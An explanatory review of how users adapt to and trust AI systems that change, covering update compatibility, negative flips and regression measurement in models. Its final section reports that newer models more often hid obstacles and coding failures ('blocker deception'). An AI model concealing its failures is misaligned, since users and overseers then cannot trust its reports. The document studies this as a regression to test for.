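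It can therefore be better to make the same change in small steps when the assistant has inferred a user's preference without telling her, and all at once when she has asked for it. A clear announcement might work like a request, because it changes her expectations before the behaviour changes.

### From menus to conversation

The results on menus only partly apply to conversational systems. When a menu item moves, a user who remembers its old position loses a second or so. Chatbot users learn how to phrase requests and which answers to check, so after an unexpected change they may have to redraft a whole document.

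Chatbot users form habits that a change can disturb. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analysed about 140,000 chat sessions from 7,955 people between April 2023 and May 2024. Users settled on ways of phrasing requests within a handful of sessions and reused them across very different tasks. When they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to experiment again. This suggests that a new model brings some relearning even when the chat window looks the same. However, these users chose to switch, and some of the experimenting may have been out of curiosity.

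Relearning can also be worth the effort. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) compares users of the image generator DALL-E 2 with users of its more capable successor, DALL-E 3. Running prompts from one model on the other separated the benefit of the better model from the benefit of the prompts people wrote for it. The adapted prompts accounted for a substantial share of the improvement. If an upgrade arrives in steps too small to notice, users may keep their old prompts and miss part of the gain. The derivation does not include this drawback of gradual change.

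The closest conversational parallel to the constantly changing menu is an experiment in *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025), in which 162 people chatted with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. For half of them, the chatbot kept one friendly, moderately formal style. For the other half, it analysed the user's last five messages at every turn and adjusted its style to match. People found the adapting chatbot less satisfying and less personal, and even rated it as less adaptive, at 3.74 out of 5 against 4.14 for the fixed one.

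Brandt and Wang suggest that style shifts from turn to turn made the chatbot seem incoherent. They advise designers to cap the size of these shifts or spread them over several turns, but they tested neither remedy. The two chatbots differed in which styles they used as well as in how often they changed style, so people may have preferred the fixed style itself rather than its consistency.

Adaptation was better received in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), in which 34 people tried versions of a proactive assistant, which offers help without being asked. On average, they rated the adaptive version higher than a static one on all five measures, including trust and satisfaction. This may be because the assistant adapted to people's preferences about its help, while Brandt and Wang's chatbot copied its users' writing style, which gives them little in return for the disruption. Neither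 experiment varied the number of steps while keeping the total change the same, so the evidence for small steps in conversation is still indirect.

Users can also set the size of a change themselves. *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 people three ways to adjust a chatbot's suggestions, for instance between budget and luxury gifts. One was a slider, another had them choose between pairs of sample answers before the conversation began, and the third learned from their reactions as they talked.

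As with the menus, no single approach suited everyone. Six people were most likely to use the slider again, three the sample answers, and five the background learning, even though it matched people's stated preferences least well. Some liked talking without managing settings, but others wanted to be able to correct what the chatbot had learned about them.

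## How trust follows a system whose reliability changes

Users learn both how an assistant behaves and how often it is right. If an update makes it less reliable, they have to revise their estimate of its reliability from the successes and errors they notice. How long that takes may depend on whether the decline is sudden or gradual.

### The delta rule

Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with the delta rule. After each answer, the user moves her estimate of the system's reliability part of the way towards the latest result:

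new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. The difference in brackets, called the prediction error, measures how surprising the result was. Some assistants use the same formula, an exponentially weighted average with a learning rate of 1 − β, to track preferences. Here it describes how the user learns.

Suppose a user thinks an assistant is right 90% of the time, and it then makes an error. With a learning rate of 0.05, her estimate falls to 85.5%. With a rate of 0.3, it falls to 63%. If the next answer is correct, the two estimates rise to 86.2% and 74.1%.

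A low rate makes her estimate respond slowly to a real change, as it does with the assistant's average. At a rate of 0.05, her estimate takes about 14 answers to move halfway from the old reliability to the new one, compared with two answers at a rate of 0.3.

The two-kernel model assumes that people keep two estimates, which start at the same value and follow the delta rule, one at a low rate and the other at a high rate. Their judgement normally matches the slow estimate, but it matches the fast one when the gap between the two exceeds a threshold. A single surprising error can create such a gap if the fast rate is high enough, and so can a run of smaller surprises.

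For example, suppose the slow rate is 0.03, the fast rate is 0.35, the threshold is 30 percentage points, and both estimates start at 90%. One error lowers the slow estimate to 87.3% and the fast one to 58.5%. The gap of 28.8 points is below the threshold, so the user still judges the assistant to be about 87% reliable. A second consecutive error lowers the estimates to 84.7% and 38%. The gap is now above the threshold, and her judgement drops to 38%. Her stated opinion changes abruptly even though the same fixed rule updates both estimates after each outcome.

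### Experiments with unannounced shifts

*Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) examines how people track changes in an automated system's reliability. Students classified ships on a map display with the help of an automated aid. For each ship, a student chose one of six types, saw the aid's recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and then saw the right answer. The student also estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct.

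Including another experiment on the same task, the research covered eight conditions and 240 participants.

| Conditions | The aid's reliability |
|---|---|
| Two | 90% or 60% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 |
| One | 75% for all 160 ships |
| Two | 95% and 55% in turn, switching every 40 ships, with one group starting high and the other low |
| Three | 90% for 40 ships, then 70%, 50% or 30% for 40, then 90% for 80 |

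Every shift in the aid's reliability came in a single step, without announcement. The students' estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it and did not fully catch up. Hutchinson and colleagues also found that a spell of low reliability kept students' estimates lower even after the aid had recovered.

The latest result strongly influenced students' estimates but was a poor guide to the next result. Students lowered their estimates after an error, even though the next recommendation was then slightly more likely to be right, because each set of ships contained a fixed number of correct recommendations.

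Members of the same group later fitted eight models to each student's estimates. Two were the delta rule and its two-kernel version. A third gave every past result equal weight, and three others assumed that people judge from a few remembered results. The seventh assumed that people keep their estimate until the evidence against it is strong, then jump to a new value. The eighth assumed no learning. The researchers compared the models on how closely they fit the estimates, with a penalty for extra parameters.

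The two-kernel model did best in seven of the eight conditions and came second in the other because of a single unusual participant. The plain delta rule also did fairly well, but its single learning rate could not explain both the strong effect of the latest result and the slow change over dozens of ships. The model that weighted all results equally did badly. It predicts that someone who has seen a system work well for a long time will hardly react when it suddenly gets worse, but most students reacted more than that.

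The group average hides large differences between people. For 83% of students, one model was clearly better than the rest, but the two-kernel model was the best for only 17% to 48% of them, depending on the condition. The model with occasional jumps was the best for 4% to 37%, and these students responded little to the latest result but did change their estimates over time.

The size of the drop may also matter. The no-learning model fit best for 47% of students with a clear result when reliability fell from 90% to 70%, compared with 26% when it fell to 50% and 4% when it fell to 30%. This pattern would be expected if many people don't notice a small, temporary decline. But each condition had only about 30 students, and some may not have tried to track the aid.

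### Why failures count for more than successes

Many experiments have found that a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 people took a memory test with an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. In each of 40 trials, they picked the image they thought they had seen before, saw the aid's recommendation and made a final choice. They then learned whether they were right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

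| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Trust fell most when people gave up a right answer because of the aid, and significantly less when they kept their right answer. An update that introduces errors may therefore damage trust less if users catch the errors before acting on them. Trust rose more when the aid corrected a mistake than when it confirmed what people already thought.

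Yang and colleagues describe the stronger effect of failures as a negativity bias, but some asymmetry follows from the delta rule itself. If a user estimates a system's reliability at 80%, an error is 80 points from that estimate and a success is only 20 points from it, so the error moves the estimate four times as far. Without such an asymmetry, trust in a system that is right four times in five would keep rising. In the experiment, a failure moved trust about three times as much as a success, with other conditions equal, so the delta rule could explain the result without any special sensitivity to failure. The comparison is rough because a trust rating is not an estimate of reliability.

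In *User Trust Dynamics* (2017), Yu, Conway and colleagues had 21 people inspect drinking glasses with four automated quality monitors, which were right 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust had fallen by an average of 0.17 after one failure, 0.32 after two in a row and 0.58 after three. The third failure lowered trust more than either of the first two. The plain delta rule does not predict this, because under that rule each further failure should lower trust less, as the user already expects more errors. The two-kernel model allows a larger fall when a run of errors crosses the threshold. Successes had the opposite pattern, with trust hardly any higher after five in a row than after four.

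Yu and colleagues also found that the same failure reduced trust less late in a block of 30 trials than early on, an effect they call the inertia of trust. Neither version of the delta rule includes this effect, since both keep their learning rates constant. If inertia continues to build over months of use, long-standing users will be slower than new ones to lower their trust when a system declines, although a 45-minute experiment cannot establish that.

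### Reliability that changes in steps

Hutchinson and colleagues tested sudden shifts in reliability. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (*Human Factors*, 2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues changed reliability in steps of 10 percentage points. Ninety-eight people looked at pictures of blue and orange squares, each for just over a second, and decided which colour was more common. This was hard because the split was 51 to 49. An automated system gave its recommendation before each picture.

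The experiment had six blocks of 50 trials. For 45 people, the system's reliability fell from 100% to 50%, and for the other 53 it rose from 50% to 100%. They rated their trust every ten trials.

In the declining group, trust fell after a delay, as the delta rule predicts. But trust also fell steadily in the improving group, even as the system went from chance-level to perfect reliability. During the block at 100% reliability, trust rose slightly among people who had started with the perfect system, but not among those whose system had improved to that level.

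A possible explanation is that people who started with a useless system stopped paying attention to how well it was doing. They did not ignore its advice altogether, since their answers became more accurate as it improved. But the delta rule needs an outcome to learn from, and people were not told whether they or the system had been right. The pictures were so difficult that they could rarely work it out themselves. *Most people don't trust automation*, a post on a Dalhousie University blog, likewise suggests that the lack of feedback contributed, since people who weren't checking the system would not have known it was getting better.

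Feedback can help trust recover, although it also reveals failures. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that trust generally rose over time when people could see that a system was accurate. Trust dropped right after the system misled them, and they did worse on the next task.

In their second experiment, Rittenberg and colleagues gave 49 new people a system that was 70% reliable, then raised its reliability to 80%, 90% and finally 100% for the last three blocks. This time trust rose for four blocks and then levelled off, even though in the first block this group trusted the system less than the group that started at 50%, and its trust was falling. The two groups are not fully comparable, because the researchers recruited them separately and the second group spent three blocks with a perfect system, while the first spent only one.

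The results suggest that later improvements raise trust only if the system is reasonably good from the start. Similarly, Yu and colleagues found that trust in their 70% monitor declined over the block but trust in their 80% monitor did not, so they put the threshold for maintaining trust somewhere between the two. In another experiment, Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues put it at about 70%. All these tasks had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. Asking a chatbot to draft a contract has no such baseline, so the 70% figure may not apply.

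### Trust in newer AI systems

Recent experiments with AI advice fit parts of this account. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), people completed a series of tasks with AI explanations, some of them deliberately misleading. Their trust during each task depended mainly on whether the current explanation was misleading, but it also declined slowly as misleading explanations accumulated, and good explanations helped rebuild it. This combination of fast and slow responses resembles the two-kernel model. However, the experiment did not test whether one failure changes trust more than one success.

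Confident errors can be especially damaging to trust. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that as few as five confidently wrong predictions reduced trust over many later interactions. When the system was overconfident about one type of question, people lowered their trust for that type. Lee and See call this functional specificity, which a single estimate of reliability leaves out.

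A lag in trust affects how people use an assistant's advice. In experiments with language-model assistants, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that adapting to the user's current level of trust could reduce errors. When the assistants adapted, users with low trust rejected good advice less often, and users with high trust accepted bad advice less often. But users had to report their trust after every interaction, and simple methods of inferring it from past interactions worked poorly.

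Yu and colleagues proposed inferring trust from reliance, which they measured by how consistently people's decisions followed the system. Once trust had settled, after about 18 trials, trust and reliance were strongly correlated for all three imperfect monitors. Over the whole block, however, they were almost uncorrelated for the 90% monitor. Hutchinson and colleagues found that periods of low reliability made people's acceptance of advice diverge from their estimates of the aid's reliability. Usage data may therefore be a poor guide to trust just after a change, when a provider would most like to know how much users trust the system.

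### One large decline or many small ones

Neither Hutchinson and colleagues nor Rittenberg and colleagues compared one large change with several small changes of the same total size, and their experiments differ too much in task and feedback to compare with each other. The prediction below is inferred from the two-kernel model rather than observed in an experiment.

Suppose an assistant's reliability falls from 90% to 30%, either overnight or by one percentage point with each answer. The user has the same learning rates and threshold as in the earlier example, which match the averages for students in one of the alternating conditions. To keep the calculation simple, each outcome is the assistant's average reliability at that point instead of a single right or wrong answer.

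| Answers since the decline began | Overnight: actual reliability | Overnight: user's estimate | Gradual: actual reliability | Gradual: user's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 55% | 88% | 90% |
| 10 | 30% | 31% | 80% | 88% |
| 20 | 30% | 30% | 70% | 85% |
| 30 | 30% | 54% | 60% | 79% |
| 60 | 30% | 40% | 30% | 57% |

After the overnight drop, the gap between the fast and slow estimates crosses the 30-point threshold at the second answer, and the user's judgement is accurate within ten answers. During the gradual decline, the gap never reaches the threshold, so her judgement keeps following the slow estimate. By the end, she thinks the assistant is almost twice as reliable as it is.

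In this calculation, how fast reliability falls matters more than the size of each step. If it fell in six steps of ten points, one every ten answers, the gap between the fast and slow estimates would not cross the threshold either. But if it fell by two points per answer, the gap would cross the threshold after 25 answers, when the assistant was down to 40%. Small steps delay the user's response only if they come slowly enough to keep the two estimates close together.

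The rebound in the overnight column is an odd feature of the model. It occurs because the user's judgement returns to the slow estimate once that estimate is within 30 points of the fast one, even though the slow estimate is still much too high. Someone who has just decided that an assistant is unreliable may not change her mind so easily. Hutchinson and colleagues found that low reliability had lasting effects.

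Using average outcomes also exaggerates the contrast between the two declines. Real answers are right or wrong, and two errors in a row can cross the threshold even if the assistant has not changed. In a gradual decline, such runs become more common, so the user's judgement would probably dip and recover several times. The model therefore implies that a gradual decline delays an accurate judgement, not that the user will never notice. Lowering an estimate is different from deciding that something is wrong. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the latter by asking people to report a decline.

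The same calculation also applies to improvements. A user who sees the outcomes will credit an assistant's improvement sooner if it happens overnight than if it happens slowly. This is a reason to make a large improvement in one step, although the user would still have to relearn the assistant's other behaviour. If she cannot judge the outcomes, as in Rittenberg and colleagues' experiments, the model makes no prediction.

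Designers of automated cars face a related choice about whether the car returns control to the driver gradually or suddenly. Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2019), in *The More You Know*, studied how such take-overs, along with malfunctions, affect trust. But a take-over is temporary, and the car may be just as reliable afterwards. Even a direct comparison of gradual and sudden take-overs would not show how people respond to a lasting decline in reliability.

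Telling users about a change may matter as much as its pace. Yu and colleagues told participants that each block used a different monitor, and average trust in the three imperfect monitors started at about the same level, 0.6 out of 1. People seem to have judged each monitor afresh, although the random order of the blocks could hide some carry-over. Rittenberg and colleagues warned more vaguely that the system's accuracy could fluctuate between locations, and the group that started at 50% did not regain its trust. If an announcement makes clear that a system is new, users may give less weight to their experience of the old one. Their trust would then adjust sooner after a decline, and an improved system would have a better chance of regaining it.

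## What a model update breaks, and how it is measured

An update can make an assistant more accurate and still leave some users worse off. Suppose a provider tests two versions of a model on the same 1,000 cases. The old version gets 800 right and the new one gets 850, but the new version fails on 50 cases that the old one got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 750 | 50 |
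| Old version wrong | 100 | 100 |

Suppose the old version of a model gets 800 of 1,000 test cases right, and the new version gets 850 right, including 750 of those 800. Accuracy rises by 5 percentage points, but the new version gets 50 cases wrong that the old version got right. These are negative flips, so the negative flip rate is 5%. Compatibility, the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right, is 750/800, or 93.75%.

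The two accuracy scores don't determine how many negative flips there are. With scores of 800 and 850 out of 1,000, there could be anywhere from 0 to 150, which would put compatibility anywhere from 100% down to 81.25%. To count the flips, testers have to run both versions on the same cases and compare the answers one by one.

Some researchers calculate the negative flip rate as a share of all cases, as above. Others calculate it as a share of the old version's successes, which gives 50/800, or 6.25%. The choice matters most when the old version was weak. If the old version got only 200 cases right and the new version gets 50 of those wrong, the rate is still 5% of all cases, but it is 25% of the old version's successes.

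Chance can also produce flips. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each case right on any run, two runs of the same version will show negative flips in 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, of cases. Testers can measure this noise by running the old version twice. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) avoid this noise by having each model always choose its most probable next word or word fragment, which makes the answers repeatable. Chatbot users usually get answers that vary from run to run.

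An overall rate does not show which users the flips affect. If all 50 lost cases involve contracts, a user who works only with contracts may find the new version much worse. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) point out that an update can improve a system and still hurt its performance for individual users. They propose personalisation to improve the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility.

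### How a more accurate system can weaken a team

Negative flips do the most harm where users have stopped checking. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a 95% accurate system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may make wrong decisions about them.

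Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible with a user's mental model if it introduces no errors in cases where the old system was right and the user trusted it. Because a developer with many users can rarely track each one's mental model, Bansal and colleagues also define the compatibility score used above, which counts every new error, whether or not anyone relied on the old answer.

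One experiment tested whether compatibility matters by having online workers play a game with an AI partner called Marvin. The workers labelled 150 objects as defective or not. For each object, they could accept Marvin's recommendation, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or work out the correct label themselves, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every recommendation would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

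After 75 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% for three groups of workers. In the first group, Marvin still made errors only on the same kind of object as before. In the second, it made errors only on some objects of that kind, such as small blue squares. In the third, it began to fail on objects it had previously got right. The third group then did worse than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, while the compatible updates in the first two groups improved results.

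The payoffs help explain why. A worker who knows exactly where Marvin fails earns an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and can earn at most 3.4 cents after it. If she doesn't notice that the errors have moved, each new error turns a gain of 4 cents into a loss of 16. New errors on 1% of objects therefore cost her an average of 0.2 cents per object, which is the most she could gain from the update. Bansal and colleagues chose a high penalty to imitate high-stakes decisions. With a lower penalty, it would take more new errors to cancel the gain.

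All three updates raised accuracy by five points in one step, but they did not disrupt the workers equally. A change in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how large a step users experience, which depends more on how much of their mental model is no longer true. The third group's results eventually stabilised as workers learned the new errors. The experiment did not test whether moving the errors in several smaller steps would have helped.

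In the game, all of Marvin's errors followed a rule with two or three features. Bansal and colleagues found that workers had more trouble learning complicated or partly random error patterns. Users of an erratic model may therefore have a weaker mental model of its errors, which leaves less for an update to break.

### What ordinary retraining does to compatibility

Bansal and colleagues also measured compatibility in three real prediction tasks: whether a convict will reoffend, whether a borrower will fail to repay and whether a patient will die in hospital. For each task, they trained a classifier on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

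| Task | Type of classifier | Performance before | Performance after | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 53% |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 66% |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 63% |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 40% |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 76% |

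Performance improved in every case, but the replacements got wrong between 24% and 60% of what the old classifiers had got right. Ordinary training doesn't use the previous version, so it does nothing to preserve that version's correct answers. These were extreme updates, however, with 25 times as much data. A replacement with a compatibility of 40%, meaning that it keeps 40% of the old classifier's correct answers, can be more accurate than the old classifier only if the old one was right less than 62.5% of the time.

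### Training a model to keep its old successes

Bansal and colleagues' remedy is to penalise new errors more heavily during training. The usual loss, L, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the new model gives to the right answer. They add a second term:

total loss = L + λ × L, if the old model got the example right

total loss = L, if the old model got it wrong

The constant λ sets how much compatibility matters. If λ is 1, the loss on each example that the old model got right counts twice. Suppose the new model gives the right answer a probability of 50%, so that L is 0.69. The total loss is 1.39 if the old model was right, and 0.69 if it was wrong.

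Increasing λ at first improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but reaching high compatibility clearly reduced accuracy. Microsoft Research's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), an account by members of the same team, advises engineers to plot this trade-off for each task before choosing a version. If compatibility would reduce accuracy too much, the account suggests explaining to users how the model has changed. But Bansal and colleagues warn that this isn't always practical, because updates can be frequent and the changes too numerous or too complex to summarise.

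Training the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, either on all examples or only where the old model was right, worked less well than penalising new errors in all three tasks. This happened because the new model copied the unreliable confidence levels of the less accurate old model.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) addresses flips caused by adding categories to an image classifier. A classifier scores an image for every category and picks the category with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the right category's score and the highest score among the others. Adding categories shrinks the margins of the old ones, so a small shift in the scores can change a correct answer to a wrong one.

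The method adds a constant to the scores of all the new categories during training. To classify images from the old categories correctly, the model has to learn to score the correct category above the new ones by a wider margin. The developers remove the constant after training, and the old categories keep their wider margins.

This alone would leave the model weak on the new categories, so it also learns to imitate the old version and a new version trained in the ordinary way on all categories, where their predictions are correct. Ricci and colleagues tested two variants, KL and LM, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. ELODI is an earlier method that trains one model to imitate a group of models.

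| Method | Negative flips | Error rate, old categories | Error rate, all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.15% | 28.40% | 32.88% |
| ELODI | 7.61% | 27.28% | 32.13% |
| Margin-preserving, KL | 6.09% | 24.68% | 32.76% |
| Margin-preserving, LM | 6.02% | 25.46% | 34.12% |

The old model was right on 74.45% of the images in its categories, so the KL variant raised compatibility from about 88% to 92%. It removed a third of the flips without increasing the overall error rate. The LM variant removed slightly more flips but increased the overall error rate by more than a percentage point, which seems a poor trade-off.

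The method left two-thirds of the flips in place and requires developers to train an extra model for every update. It also needs a fixed list of categories, which a chatbot that writes free text does not have. For language models, Sheng and Lu point to Echterhoff and colleagues (2024), who train an adapter, a small add-on to the model, to make a new version more compatible with the old one.

### Regression rates in language models

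Sheng and Lu measured negative flips in five updates of small open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. The models came out between late 2023 and spring 2025. In one example, both versions had to calculate the weekly income of a teacher with five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday. The old model correctly answered $7,425, but the new one answered $2,925, which would be right if the teacher had only five classes from Monday to Friday combined.

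| Test | Old successes lost, lowest and highest of the five updates |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.6% to 23.6% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 5.2% to 55.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10.4% to 25.4% |
| MBPP (programming) | 10.1% to 14.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 24.7% to 29.3% |
| GPQA (difficult multiple choice) | 29.4% to 47.2% |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations of test and update. The largest loss of old successes on MATH came from an update of the model Mistral. The updated model's accuracy was 1.8 points higher, but it failed 248 of the 449 problems the old version had solved.

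The multiple-choice figures probably overstate how much the updates broke. The models had to answer these questions without reasoning first, and on GPQA they did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Many of the old versions' correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which a new version is not especially likely to repeat.

More recent commercial models also get some cases wrong that their earlier versions got right. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of several models grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3. They kept the prompt the same and counted a grade as correct if it matched a human's. The table gives results for the UMBRELA prompt, with agreement averaged over two datasets. The compatibility figures are estimates from these averages.

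| Update | Agreement with humans | Negative flips, share of all grades | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 58% to 37% | 28.0% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 59% to 46% | 22.6% | 62% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 23% to 38% | 6.7% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | 53% to 58% | 5.7% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 Flash | 43% to 50% | 4.8% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | 48% to 49% | 2.3% | 95% |

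Yu and colleagues' other results fit only if the 28.0% is a share of all grades, although they describe it as a share of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades. They report that going from Llama 3 to 3.1 loses 6.7% and going back loses 21.8%. The difference of 15 points matches the rise in agreement, as it should if both rates are shares of all grades. GPT-5 Mini therefore lost about half of its predecessor's correct grades rather than a quarter. The Llama update also looks worse when measured by the share of correct grades lost. Its flip rate is close to that of the Flash Lite update, but the older Llama model had fewer correct grades, so the update lost a much larger share of them.

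The losses also depended on the prompt. In a method called EXAM, the model rates how well a passage answers a set of questions, and these ratings determine the grade. With EXAM, the change from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini flipped 11.5% of grades instead of 28.0%, and agreement with humans rose. But the update from Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 Flash flipped more grades with EXAM, 11.5% instead of 4.8%. A company therefore can't infer much from another company's good experience with an update, even if both use the model for the same task.

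To check for noise, Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash models three times and found that overall agreement varied by less than 0.1 points. But individual grades can flip in opposite directions between runs while overall agreement stays stable, so some of the smaller flip rates may still be partly due to chance.

The Gemini Flash results suggest that smaller updates break less. Google released versions 3.5 to 3.8 between May and September 2026, and the flip rate declined over the series. But small losses can add up. If ten consecutive updates each have a compatibility of 95%, and no lost success returns, the last version keeps only about 60% of the first version's successes. Each release looks safe compared with the one before, so testers also need to compare it with a much earlier version.

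### Predicting which answers will flip

If a provider could tell which answers an update had probably broken, it could send those requests to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, including confidence and likelihood drift. Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own answer. Likelihood drift measures how much more probability the new model assigns to its answer than the old model assigns to that same answer. They scored each sign by the probability that it ranks a random negative flip above a random case that did not flip, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

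| Test | New model's confidence, if the old answer is known to be right | New model's confidence, all cases | Likelihood drift, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.82 to 0.85 | 0.59 to 0.63 | not tested |
| GPQA | 0.66 to 0.75 | 0.54 to 0.60 | not tested |
| GSM8K | 0.62 to 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.76 | 0.51 to 0.64 |
| MATH | 0.57 to 0.68 | 0.51 to 0.63 | 0.51 to 0.59 |
| HumanEval | 0.61 to 0.81 | 0.55 to 0.79 | 0.52 to 0.76 |
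| MBPP | 0.62 to 0.81 | 0.57 to 0.61 | 0.51 to 0.72 |

On MMLU-Pro, low confidence in the new model seems to be a good warning sign of a negative flip, but only among questions that the old model answered correctly. A provider does not know which questions those are when a user asks something new. Over all questions, the score falls to about 0.6, probably because the new model is also unsure about many questions that the old one got wrong, and these can't be negative flips.

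Other signs were worse at predicting negative flips. Attention entropy measures how widely a model spreads its attention over the text. Adding it to confidence lowered the score on MMLU-Pro by as much as 0.07. The old model's confidence scored 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro when the model's answer was known to be right, but only 0.44 to 0.64 on HumanEval, so negative flips are not just questions that the old model barely got right. Combining several comparisons of the two models rarely worked better than using the best single comparison.

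A larger difference between the two models' probabilities for the possible answers predicted flips on multiple-choice questions almost perfectly, but only when the old answer was known to be right. Any change of answer is then a flip by definition, so the result is not very informative. Over all MMLU-Pro questions, one measure of this difference scored 0.67 to 0.77 at predicting flips.

Sheng and Lu also simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In one update, selecting requests by low confidence caught 40% of the flips on GSM8K, while selecting them by comparing the two models caught 27%. In another update, on HumanEval, confidence caught none and the comparison caught 29%. Sending requests back can also lose correct answers, because the old model gets some questions wrong that the new one gets right. Accuracy clearly improved only with the comparison on HumanEval,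 and that gain of 1.8 points came from five repaired flips. The comparison also requires running both models and having access to their internal probabilities, so customers of a closed model usually can't do it themselves.

### Lost ability or changed behaviour

A negative flip shows that the new version gave a wrong answer, but not that it has lost the ability to give the right one. Critics made this point about Chen, Zaharia and Zou's 2023 study of ChatGPT. The first version of the study tested GPT-4 only on numbers that were prime, and found that accuracy fell from 97.6% for the March model to 2.4% for the June model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), found that the March model nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June model nearly always answered that it was not, without either model really testing whether it was prime.

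The fall from 84% to 51% comes from a later version of the study that also included composite numbers. If half the numbers are composite, a model that always answers "prime" scores 50%, and so does an updated version that always answers "composite". Accuracy has not changed, but compatibility is zero because the updated version gets every number wrong that the old one got right.

Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to the programming test. It counted code as a failure if it would not run exactly as the model wrote it, and the June model often added formatting marks around its code. A person could ignore the marks, but software that ran the code automatically would have stopped working. The critics were right that the study did not show a loss of ability, but for a company using such software, the change in behaviour was as disruptive as a loss of ability would have been.

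The difference between a changed habit and a lost ability matters more for repairing the damage. A customer can often correct a changed habit with a new prompt or a few lines of software, but these fixes won't restore a lost ability. A fault in the provider's serving software can look like either problem.

Many of the regressions Yu and colleagues found look like changes in how the model grades. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the reasoning of older and newer Gemini Flash models in thousands of cases where the newer one went wrong. With the UMBRELA prompt, the newer model gave too much weight to one aspect of the passage in 31% of cases and read the criteria too strictly in 14%. With EXAM, it dismissed slightly relevant passages as irrelevant in 33% of cases, and in another 18% it reasoned soundly but gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. The researchers checked only 50 of these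 classifications by hand, and the classifying model belonged to the family under test.

### Regressions in conduct

An update can also change how honestly a model reports on its work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which announced two models released in November 2026, reports that they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this behaviour, which it calls "blocker deception".

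The New Stack, a technology news site, reported that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's tests. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, notes that the headline does not give the basis for the comparison. The number of additional hidden failures also depends on the starting rate. Doubling from 1% to 2% would add one in every hundred chances, while doubling from 20% to 40% would add twenty.

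An update that makes an agent less likely to report its failures can cancel out a gain in ability. Suppose an agent fails on 10 tasks in 100 and reports 9 of those failures, while the new version fails on 8 and reports 6. The new version succeeds more often, but a user who relies on its reports now accepts two bad results instead of one. She may also come to trust it too much, because she can learn only from the failures she notices. Accuracy tests would show only the improvement, so a provider that reruns previously successful cases before a release needs to include some where the right response is to admit failure.

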